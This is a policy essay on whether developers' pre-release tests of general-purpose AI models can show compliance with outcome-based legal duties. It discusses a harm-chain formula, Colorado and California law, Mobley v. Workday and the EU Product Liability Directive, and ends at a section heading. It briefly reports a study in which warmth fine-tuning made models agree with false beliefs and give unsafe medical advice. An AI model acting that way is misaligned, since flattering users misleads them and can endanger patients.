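# Can pre-deployment testing of general-purpose AI models support obligations defined by outcomes?

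## Models, deployments and the steps between a test and a harm

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks and build into many products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Before releasing such a model, the organisation that trained it (the developer) tests it by giving it exam questions, trying to provoke dangerous answers and counting how often it misbehaves. These are upstream tests because they happen before anyone uses the model in practice.

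An outcome-based obligation is a legal duty whose breach or target depends on effects on people. For example, an employer's software might reject more women than men, or a patient with chest pain might stay at home on a chatbot's advice. When the developer tests the model, neither the employer's software nor the patient's conversation exists yet. Using the tests as evidence about the harm therefore requires several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail on its own.

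Older kinds of AI were easier to test. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) describes how a company tests a system it has trained for a single task, such as predicting who will repay a loan. The company holds back some past cases whose outcomes it knows, runs the system on them and counts the errors. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and a second tester can repeat the exercise. A language model learns by filling in missing words across an enormous body of text, so there is no comparable task on which to count its errors. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and to fit into a variety of downstream systems.

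### One model, three products

In a hypothetical example, three companies build products on the same model. A recruitment-software firm sells employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A health company offers a symptom checker that advises people on whether to seek care. The third company gives the model a name and a personality and offers it as a companion to chat with every evening.

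The deployer is the organisation that uses a model, or a product built on it, on real people or tasks. For the hiring tool, the deployer is the employer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the software firm between the model's developer and the employer a downstream AI developer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For the other two products, the same company builds the product and deploys it. Sometimes one company fills every role, as when a developer offers its own model to the public as a chatbot.

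The people who can be harmed also differ in whether they use the model themselves. The patient and the lonely user type to it directly, but the job applicant never sees it, because the recruiter is the one using it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) lists six groups around an AI system: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The hiring tool shows why the last two are listed separately, since the recruiter is an end-user and the applicant belongs to an affected community.

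Each firm also changes what it has bought. It writes standing instructions, connects databases and tools, adds filters, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the firm's own examples. Wang and Barocas point out that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer made it, and that the developer may not know that the fine-tuning happened or what it was for. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to put an AI system into service, calls the result a configured system, meaning the model plus its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. The decision to deploy covers this whole system, but the developer's test results cover only one part of it.

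### What a developer can observe before release

Upstream tests measure capabilities and propensities. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to elicit it, and a propensity is how often the model does something under given conditions. A model may be able to write a cruel message but almost never write one, so capabilities and propensities need different tests.

The most common capability test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. For the symptom checker, this might be a set of medical licensing questions. The tester observes the share of questions the model answers correctly, but even that result needs careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues note that models can reach the correct option in a multiple-choice test by shortcuts, and that for some models the questions were already in the training data. In *Open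 Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) regard benchmarks as most useful for showing that a capability exists, and as a poor guide to how likely the capability is to be used or how serious its use would be.

In red teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail. Unlike a benchmark, they can adapt as they go. A successful attack shows that a certain failure is possible and roughly how hard it was to produce, but not how often ordinary users will meet it, because the red team chose its inputs to cause trouble. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that none exist. According to Bengio and colleagues, the result depends heavily on who is on the team, what instructions and access they have, and how many rounds they get.

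Propensity tests measure a rate by running the model many times on a set of prompts and counting failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts, scored under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added answers where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest added gibberish. Google's Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of answers and produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6%. A failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester counted. For a legal duty, the useful definition of failure is whatever leads to the harm in the statute, which may not be any of these three.

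Finally, a developer can run a trial in which it recruits people, gives some of them the model, and observes what they do. Only this kind of test covers how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help, and another in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it had slowed them by 19%. Neither a benchmark nor a survey of the programmers could have detected that slowdown. However, trials are slow and expensive, and the volunteers in medical trials are usually pretending to be ill.

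### From a test score to a number of harms

To see where each kind of evidence fits, it helps to write out how a harm comes about in a deployment:

**harms = number of uses × share in a risky setting × rate of bad outputs × share acted on uncorrected × chance that acting causes harm**

For the symptom checker, the number of uses is the number of conversations, and the risky setting is an urgent symptom. A bad output is an answer that plays the symptom down. Someone acts on it uncorrected if they stay at home and nobody talks them out of it. The last factor accounts for people who should have gone to hospital but recover anyway.

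In probability notation, with *R* for the risky setting, *B* for a bad output, *A* for acting on it, *H* for harm and *N* for the number of uses, the expected number of harms is

$$N \times P(R) \times P(B \mid R) \times P(A \mid B, R) \times P(H \mid A, B, R)$$

The bar means "given that". Each factor is a rate among the cases that got through the previous step, so the third is the error rate on urgent conversations and excludes conversations about, for example, recipes. Written this way, the product is exact for harms that pass through all the steps. It doesn't account for how severe each harm is.

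Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Work on AI misuse follows the same pattern. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses a formula that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines how often someone starts a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end and how much damage results.

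The closest precedent comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write the expected loss per decision as

$$P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

where *F* is a failure, *H* a harm, *S* its severity, and *A* now stands for the level of automation. They call the three terms technical risk, deployment risk and consequence risk. Their illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty software placed orders with nobody in a position to stop it. The probabilities they attach to the case are only for show (they work backwards from one loss to a 98% chance of failure, which no single event can establish). The separation is the valuable part. A company can lower the middle term by putting a person or an off-switch between the output and the action, without touching the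 model at all.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two products run on the same model, and each handles 100,000 conversations. One is a general-purpose chatbot, and the other is a medical triage service in which a nurse reviews the answers. The last factor is 1 for both, so every bad answer that someone acts on does harm. Srivastava and Sah make the same simplification in one of their theorems.

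| Factor | General chatbot | Triage service | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 | Deployer, once the product is in use |
| Share about urgent symptoms | 1% | 50% | Deployer, once the product is in use |
| Urgent conversations answered badly | 2% | 2% | Developer, before release, with realistic questions |
| Bad answers acted on uncorrected | 30% | 5% | Deployer; a user trial gives an approximation |
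| Chance that acting causes harm | 1 | 1 | Whoever can follow up the patients |
| **Harms** | **6** | **50** | |

The chatbot and the triage service use the same model, with the same test score. The chatbot has 1,000 urgent conversations, 20 bad answers and 6 harms. The triage service has 50,000 urgent conversations and 1,000 bad answers, of which the nurse catches 95% and misses 50.

No one could tell from that score alone which product harms more people. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* estimates failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, which is fair when the test prompts resemble the traffic. Here that gives 2,000 failures for each product, which is 40 times the triage service's harms and over 300 times the chatbot's.

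The triage service harms eight times as many people as the chatbot, but an urgent patient who uses it runs a 0.1% risk of harm, against 0.6% with the chatbot. Which product counts as safer therefore depends on whether a duty limits the number of injuries or the risk to each patient.

The number of harms in this example also depends heavily on the nurse. If the nurse gets tired and catches 90% of the errors instead of 95%, the harms double to 100, and the developer would have to halve the model's error rate to compensate. If the nurse still caught 95%, the model's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.24% to bring the triage service down to the chatbot's 6 harms.

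So the rate of bad outputs is the only one of the five factors that the developer can estimate with any confidence before release. It may have a fair idea of the first two if it runs its own chatbot and has records from an earlier model. For a product another firm has yet to design, it would be guessing.

Even the third factor, the only one that belongs to the developer, varies with how a query is worded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query without changing its meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 2% error rate on tidy test cases might have a very different rate on messages from frightened people typing with one hand. The paper also reports that estimates taken over many queries accurately approximated the risk on queries the researchers had not used. The third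 factor therefore seems measurable if the developer's sample of queries resembles those the model will receive, but the developer may not be able to get such a sample for somebody else's product.

A second complication is that the factors depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. Suppose the health company measured the nurse's 95% catch rate by planting obvious mistakes. The model's real mistakes will cluster in odd, ambiguous cases, where nurses also do worse. The formula still holds, but only if it uses the nurse's catch rate on the model's own errors, which nobody can measure until the model and the nurse work together. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on how the deployer has automated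 the task. Srivastava is right to drop that assumption in *R-BED*, because changes to prompts and tools change the errors.

Some harms do not pass through the chain. Srivastava insists that a failure and a harm are different events, and that harm can arise from a system working as intended. The hiring tool might assess every CV defensibly and still pass over one group more often than another, a harm that becomes visible only when someone compares the groups. If the companion chatbot does damage over months of conversations, a rate of bad outputs per reply may miss it, so the tester must first decide whether to count a message, a session or a whole relationship as one "use". The chain can still help identify what is missing in these cases, but it is not a reliable way to forecast harm from a benchmark score.

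### Whether the score predicts anything

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the result that matters, measured later and independently. The idea comes from psychological testing. An employer who gives applicants an aptitude test can check a year later whether the high scorers do the job better. If they don't, the test has little predictive validity for that job, however carefully psychologists wrote the questions.

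A perfectly repeatable score can fail this check because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for AI benchmarks, the test may cover too little of what it is supposed to measure. Somebody also has to specify in advance what result the score should predict. For hiring tools, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) puts job analysis first, which means working out what the job involves and identifying that result. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this analysis because it does not know the job.

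Researchers use the term differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses it for whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) uses it for rank correlation, meaning whether the systems that score highest on the test also do best on cases outside it. In the mildest version, those cases are a random held-out part of the same benchmark. According to the paper, passing this version is uninformative, but failing it is "damning". A ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it is much less useful for an outcome-based obligation, which depends on how much harm occurs. In the example above, both products run the same model, so even a perfect ranking of models would not explain the 6 and the 50.

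*InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested whether simulations can predict how well AI systems interview people for research. The researchers ran five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated interviewees and then with real people, and compared the 15 pairs of average scores. The simulations predicted the human results, though the paper warns about judging subjective experience without human data. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and interview quality is a very different outcome from preventing injuries. But the study measured the same systems in both settings, which is the least a claim of predictive validity requires.

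The broadest assessment of general-purpose models is by Bengio and colleagues. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict" how useful or risky it will be in practice. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are named after. Benchmark results do not reliably carry over to behaviour in use, which depends on who the users are and what they do. And no tester can foresee every way a widely used model will fail.

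Two of the cited studies fit the chain closely. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The maker of a companion chatbot would add this kind of warmth, which would raise the third factor while the developer's published score still looked good. In the other study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

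This finding is a judgement about the field, based on studies published before December 2025, and "does not reliably predict" is a weaker claim than "does not predict". Bengio and colleagues also limited the 2026 edition to emerging risks and left out bias, so it does not directly apply to the hiring tool. Still, others have reached much the same view. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, Tiedrich sees a consensus forming across jurisdictions that the gap exists. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) offers a simple explanation: real tasks are usually more complex and more varied than test tasks.

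We can be more confident that test results err than about which way they err. Bengio and colleagues think tests mostly overstate how useful a model is. Jackson and colleagues warn that an assessor who looks only at capabilities and ignores their context can either underestimate or overestimate harm. For example, a worrying test score overstates the harm if a nurse catches nearly all of the model's mistakes, while a reassuring score is worthless if the deployer then retrains the model to be agreeable.

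## Legal duties defined by outcomes

The developer's legal duty determines how much it matters that a test predicts harm poorly. A legislature worried about software that rejects more women than men can forbid that result outright. It can also require companies to take reasonable care to avoid the result, to follow management steps that should make it less common, or only to disclose what they know.

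### Four duties, and what a test can do for each

| Duty | What counts as a breach | What a developer's test before release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure a result | The bad result happens | It cannot prove compliance, unless the law defines the result as a test score |
| Take reasonable care | The company neglects a harm that it could have foreseen | It can support a defence, and it can show what the company knew |
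| Run a risk-management process | The company skips a required step or does it badly | It can prove that the testing step took place |
| Disclose | The company withholds or misstates required information | It can show what the company knew, and so what it had to disclose |

The disparate impact rules in American employment law come close to the first duty. An applicant can sue over a hiring practice that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to, but the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job. If an employer uses an AI model to screen applicants, the model's developer can't show in advance that the employer will comply, because the employer hasn't yet rejected anyone with it.

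A law can avoid this problem by defining the required outcome as a test score. For years, limits on car emissions largely worked this way, with emissions measured in a laboratory test rather than on the road. Volkswagen then fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only during it, so the cars passed but polluted more on the road.

Under a duty of care, a bad test result can hurt a developer much more than a good one helps it. A court can question a good result by asking whether the test was realistic and whether a careful company would have tested further. But suppose a developer finds that its model marks down CVs with career gaps, and releases the model anyway. It can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A competitor that never ran the test may look less at fault, unless the law also holds companies responsible for what they *should*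 have found.

Compliance with a process duty is the easiest kind to prove with a test, but it provides the least information about harm. If the law requires a bias assessment, a dated report shows that the company did one, even if the assessment was poor and the product goes on to discriminate.

### When each duty works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and considers when a regulator should intervene at each stage. Rules about outputs, usually called performance-based regulation, suit cases where the regulator can measure the output. Rules about actions, such as requiring a filter on a chimney, suit industries whose firms are similar enough to use the same remedy. Where firms differ and outputs are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer favour management-based regulation, which requires each firm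 to study its own hazards, write a plan and keep records. Food safety is one of their examples. Inspectors can't test every item of food, and a cannery needs different precautions from a bakery.

By this reasoning, an employer is a sensible target for a result duty. It knows who applied and who got an interview, and after a few thousand applications anyone with the records can compare interview rates between groups. The developer of a general-purpose model is a much worse target. It may not know that the employer exists, and the model's effect on who gets an interview is mixed with the effects of the employer's own choices. *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based rules for AI generally, because its uses vary widely and the systems keep changing.

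There is some evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do, rather than just produce paperwork. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American state laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, and found that plants under these laws cut their releases more than other plants did. The finding may not carry over to AI developers, because a factory manager can weigh the chemical that the plan is supposed to reduce, while a developer has no comparable way to measure unfair rejections by unknown employers.

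The usefulness of disclosure depends on whether the recipient can act on the information. An employer choosing between two hiring tools could compare their error rates on realistic CVs. A rejected applicant who learns that software influenced the decision can ask for a review, but cannot check the software.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado enacted a duty of care for AI developers and abandoned it two years later. *Senate Bill 24-205*, approved in May 2024, defined "algorithmic discrimination" by its outcome, as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact. The bill required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of such discrimination arising from the systems' intended and contracted uses. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in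 making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care.

The act attached process and disclosure duties to the duty of care. If a developer complied with them and with any rules from the attorney general, it gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would have had to overcome that presumption in an enforcement action. A company's lawyers could therefore treat the duty of care largely as a matter of documentation.

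The statute required a developer to describe to deployers how it had evaluated the system, before making it available, for performance and mitigation of discrimination. The developer also had to disclose limitations that it knew of or could reasonably foresee, so it couldn't leave out a foreseeable limitation because it hadn't tested for it. However, the statute set no minimum standard for the evaluation and no passing score, so on its wording a developer could meet the duty to describe its testing by accurately describing a poor test.

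The 2024 act also gave a developer 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers if its continuing tests showed that a deployed system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so. A test that revealed a risk of discrimination before release didn't trigger this duty, because the system had to be in use already. But it did make the risk a known one, which the developer then had to include in its documentation.

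The act also gave companies a reason to look for violations. A developer had a defence if it discovered a violation through red teaming, user feedback or internal review, cured it, and complied with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The developer had to prove all of this. The defence and the presumption applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, and gave no protection in a discrimination suit by an applicant.

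Employers and other deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and check every year that the system was not causing discrimination. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties. Deployers were therefore responsible for regularly reviewing real decisions, which is roughly in line with Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning.

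The act imposed only a narrow duty on developers of general-purpose models. It exempted conversational tools whose use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless the tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. If a recruiter had pasted CVs into a chatbot and followed its ranking, the act would have applied to the chatbot. Even then, the developer's duty of care covered only risks from intended and contracted uses, so a developer that had never offered the chatbot for hiring would have owed those applicants very little.

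### The lawsuit and the repeal

The legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On 27 April the federal district court ordered Weiser not to begin enforcing the act until he had completed his rules and the court had ruled in the case. The order also covers any legislation amending the 2024 act, according to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, an analysis written for the legislature (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026).

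Legislators introduced a replacement four days after the order. The Colorado General Assembly's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that it first passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new duties start on 1 January 2027, six months after the old act's start date. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer. Nobody learned how a court would have interpreted "reasonable care" for the developer of an AI model, or how good the developer's testing would have had to be.

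The lawsuit continued after the law it concerned was replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was still under way and that enforcement remained suspended. The replacement formally "repeals and reenacts" the earlier provisions, and Armstrong and Vivek treat the timing of its enforcement as dependent on the court. Companies may therefore have duties from January that the attorney general can't yet enforce.

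### What replaced it

The new act is mostly about disclosure. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, it dropped the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. To qualify, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter would normally be covered.

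A developer covered by the act must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the intended uses and the known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

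It must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. The list does not require the developer to describe how it tested the system.

The new act also covers only known limitations, whereas the old one covered those that were known *or reasonably foreseeable*. A developer that tests its model on CVs and finds a bias must now report it, but this part of the act doesn't penalise a developer that has nothing to report because it never ran the test. The disclosure duty is therefore a weak way to produce evidence. Developers still have other reasons to test, because employers may insist on seeing results before they buy and discrimination law still applies.

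The attorney general's first draft rules, issued in August, would help only a little, because developers can pass on only what they have found. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require disclosures that give deployers accurate expectations of a system's known limitations. Developers' instructions should also explain how to monitor the system, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate.

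#### Intended use and unknown components

Senate Bill 26-189 applies the disclosure duties only where someone marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to influence consequential decisions. It also excludes conversational tools if nobody offers or intends them for such decisions and their use policy prohibits that use. The maker of a general chatbot can meet the use-policy condition by adding the prohibition to its terms of use, regardless of its test results.

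The act is harder to apply to a model inside another company's product. It counts the maker of a component as a developer if the maker designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in a covered system. It excludes a maker whose component another company integrates into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". It also excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the technology in a way that changes its intended use.

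When the recruitment-software firm builds a CV ranker on a general-purpose model, the model's developer counts as a developer under the act if it signed a contract to supply a hiring product. If the firm opened an ordinary account and never mentioned hiring, the model's developer probably doesn't count, because the act requires actual knowledge and it isn't enough that the developer could have guessed. The text is unclear about what happens if the developer finds out a year later. A separate provision applies the documentation duties once a developer becomes aware of consequential use, but only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. This may discourage developers from looking closely at what their customers are building.

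The August draft dealt with chains of suppliers through "midstream developers", firms that build one covered system into another and pass the product on. Its example is a company that sells an application built on third-party language models. The company must obtain the documentation that the act requires from upstream developers, "to the extent possible", and make it available to its customers. This works if the model's developer had to write the documentation in the first place. If the intended-use limit or the component exclusion applies, there may be nothing to obtain. (The EU takes a different approach and requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for the businesses that build on them.)

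#### Dividing the fault

Companies can still be liable for outcomes under the new act, Senate Bill 26-189, because it preserves existing discrimination law. Either a developer or a deployer may be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws for a decision that the technology materially influenced, and liability is divided according to relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

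The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights. A company also can't defend against a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with the act.

Meeting its documentation duties can help a developer that wants its customers to bear the cost of unexpected uses. The act voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct. That restriction doesn't apply to a developer that met its documentation duties if the deployer's use was one the developer neither intended nor contracted for.

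Before fault can be divided, someone has to establish that the software influenced the decision. The attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October would create a presumption of material influence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the presumption as applying when an output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the decision. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

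Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also covers a recruiter who reaches the same view independently. The objection is logically right, because agreement between a recruiter and a ranking doesn't show that the ranking changed the decision. But the applicant can't know how the recruiter decided, and the employer has the records. Under the presumption, the law assumes that a person acted on the output, which a test of the model could never establish. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

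The attorney general held a hearing on the rules on 26 October and must adopt final ones by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw reports that the covering letter to the October draft promised that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $20,000, but until 2030 the attorney general must generally first give the company 60 days to fix it, if it can be fixed and is neither knowing nor repeated.

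The act applies much less to the symptom checker and the companion chatbot. It exempts medical devices under federal oversight from most of its provisions. It also exempts most health providers and insurers covered by federal health-privacy law from those provisions, except in employment. The companion would come under a separate Colorado law, the Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect in January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must have protocols for responding to suicidal users and must report annually to the attorney general. These are process and disclosure duties aimed at preventing suicide, and an operator can meet them even if a user dies by suicide.

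### California and testing as evidence

California's employment regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, prohibit employers from using an automated-decision system that discriminates against applicants or employees on a protected ground, subject to the usual defences. The duty depends on the result, but anti-bias testing is relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them, as well as the absence of any testing.

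This avoids the weakness in Colorado's word "known", because an employer's failure to look counts against it. A good test can also help the employer, but it isn't decisive. Apart from the question of how reliable bias tests are, the criteria in the regulations show why an employer shouldn't rely on its supplier's results. For example, a developer might have tested the base model on invented CVs eighteen months earlier, before the software firm fine-tuned the model and the employer added its own job criteria. That test would be weak support for a defence because it is old and covers a different system.

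California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions begin to apply in January 2027. They generally require businesses to offer people either an opt-out from significant automated decisions or a human appeal. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for systems used solely to assess ability to perform in admissions or hiring, provided the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception would need evidence that the tool works for the job in question, which is close to evidence of predictive validity.

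### Mobley v. Workday

Suppliers can also face claims under discrimination law much older than these regulations. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that ran on Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday itself in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

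In July 2024 a federal court in California let much of the case proceed. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over part of a traditional hiring function to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

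These rulings decided that a supplier can't avoid liability merely because somebody else was the employer. They didn't decide whether the software discriminates. Their reasoning depends on delegation, which fits a firm that sells a screening product much better than the developer of the underlying language model. An employer that hands screening to a software firm hasn't obviously delegated anything to the developer whose model the firm uses. To hold the developer liable, an applicant would probably need evidence that it had taken on some of the hiring work.

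### Who should answer for the result

Developers object that outcome duties punish them for choices they don't control. The numbers in the following example are invented, but they show why the objection has force. A hiring tool scores every applicant. The scores of men and of women each follow a bell curve with the same spread, but equally qualified women score slightly lower on average. The gap is *d* standard deviations. The employer interviews everyone above a cut-off *c*, measured in standard deviations above the men's average. The impact ratio, which here is women's selection rate divided by men's, is

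$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+d)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Gap between women's and men's scores | Employer's cut-off passes half of the men | Employer's cut-off passes 5% of the men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.92 | 0.81 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. With a gap of 0.2, the employer with the generous cut-off stays above 0.8 and the selective employer falls well below it, even though both use the same model and the same scores. The ratios differ only because the employers chose different cut-offs, and the developer could not have predicted either ratio without knowing the cut-off. Requiring the developer to guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8 for every employer would make it responsible for how many people its customers choose to interview.

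But only the developer can change the model. A selective employer with 20 vacancies and thousands of applicants can't interview half of them. If the developer halves the gap, that employer's ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.81 with the same cut-off. The improvement would also reach every other employer using the tool, including those too small to notice the problem in their own records.

The software firm may also be able to reduce the gap by fine-tuning the model or adjusting its scores, and the employer can buy a different tool. The firm may find this hard, though, if it knows little about how the developer made the model. Calabresi (1970) argued in *The Costs of Accidents* for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. In this example, that could be the developer for the gap and the employer for the cut-off, which is an argument against giving either of them the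 whole duty.

The developer could reasonably be held responsible for the gap, at least for uses it has sold the model for, because it can estimate the gap before release with realistic applications and act on what it finds. The impact ratio makes more sense as the employer's responsibility. Under Colorado's rule of relative fault, a court could divide responsibility in a similar way after the event, if it had both the developer's measurements and the employer's cut-offs. The new act requires both companies to keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with it. For the developer, these include version identifiers, changelogs and notices of updates. The act does not expressly require the developer to keep its test results.

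## Test results as evidence in liability claims

A test's weak predictive validity is less of a problem for a court considering compensation than for a regulator trying to prevent harm, because the harm has already happened. The court has to decide whether the product was unsafe, whether that caused the injury and, under some rules, whether the company could have known it was unsafe. A developer's old test reports can be evidence on each point.

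Suppose a patient with chest pain asks the symptom checker whether to go to hospital. It recommends rest, and the patient has a heart attack at home. The patient survives with lasting damage and sues both the health company and the developer of the underlying model.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes liability without fault. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful.

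The rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. A symptom checker that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the previous directive, from 1985, unless its maker later changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

Member states must also bring laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December. It is unclear how many of the 27 will meet that deadline. In a country that misses it, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

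The directive compensates for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A rejected job applicant therefore can't use the directive, however badly the hiring tool did in tests, and has to rely on discrimination law.

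### How tests would count in the patient's claim

#### Software and defects

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It doesn't cover information itself, so a reader can't sue under it over a mistake in an e-book. The health company might argue that the chatbot's advice was only information. The patient would reply that the complaint is about the software that produced the advice. That seems the better reading, but courts have yet to rule on the question, and test results have no bearing on it.

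Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test for expected safety is what the public at large may expect, not what the patient hoped for or the company intended. Suppose the developer's test found that the model played down 2% of urgent symptoms. The directive sets no threshold for that rate. The patient's lawyers might compare it with the error rate of a telephone service staffed by nurses, and the company's lawyers with the rates of rival chatbots. A product isn't defective just because a rival is better.

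A good test result helps the defence in a product liability claim, but a product can pass every test its maker chose and still be unsafe. The lack of a test doesn't prove a defect, because the court judges the product rather than the company's effort.

The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. That includes some misuse, such as predictable behaviour by children or inattentive people, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Terms of use that tell users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice would therefore protect the company much less than similar terms can protect a developer in Colorado. Good results on clearly written exam questions would be weak evidence if the patient had typed a confused, misspelt message. A bad result on such messages would show that the developer had foreseen them, and a developer that had never tested the model on them would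 still have trouble calling them unforeseeable.

#### Component makers and updates

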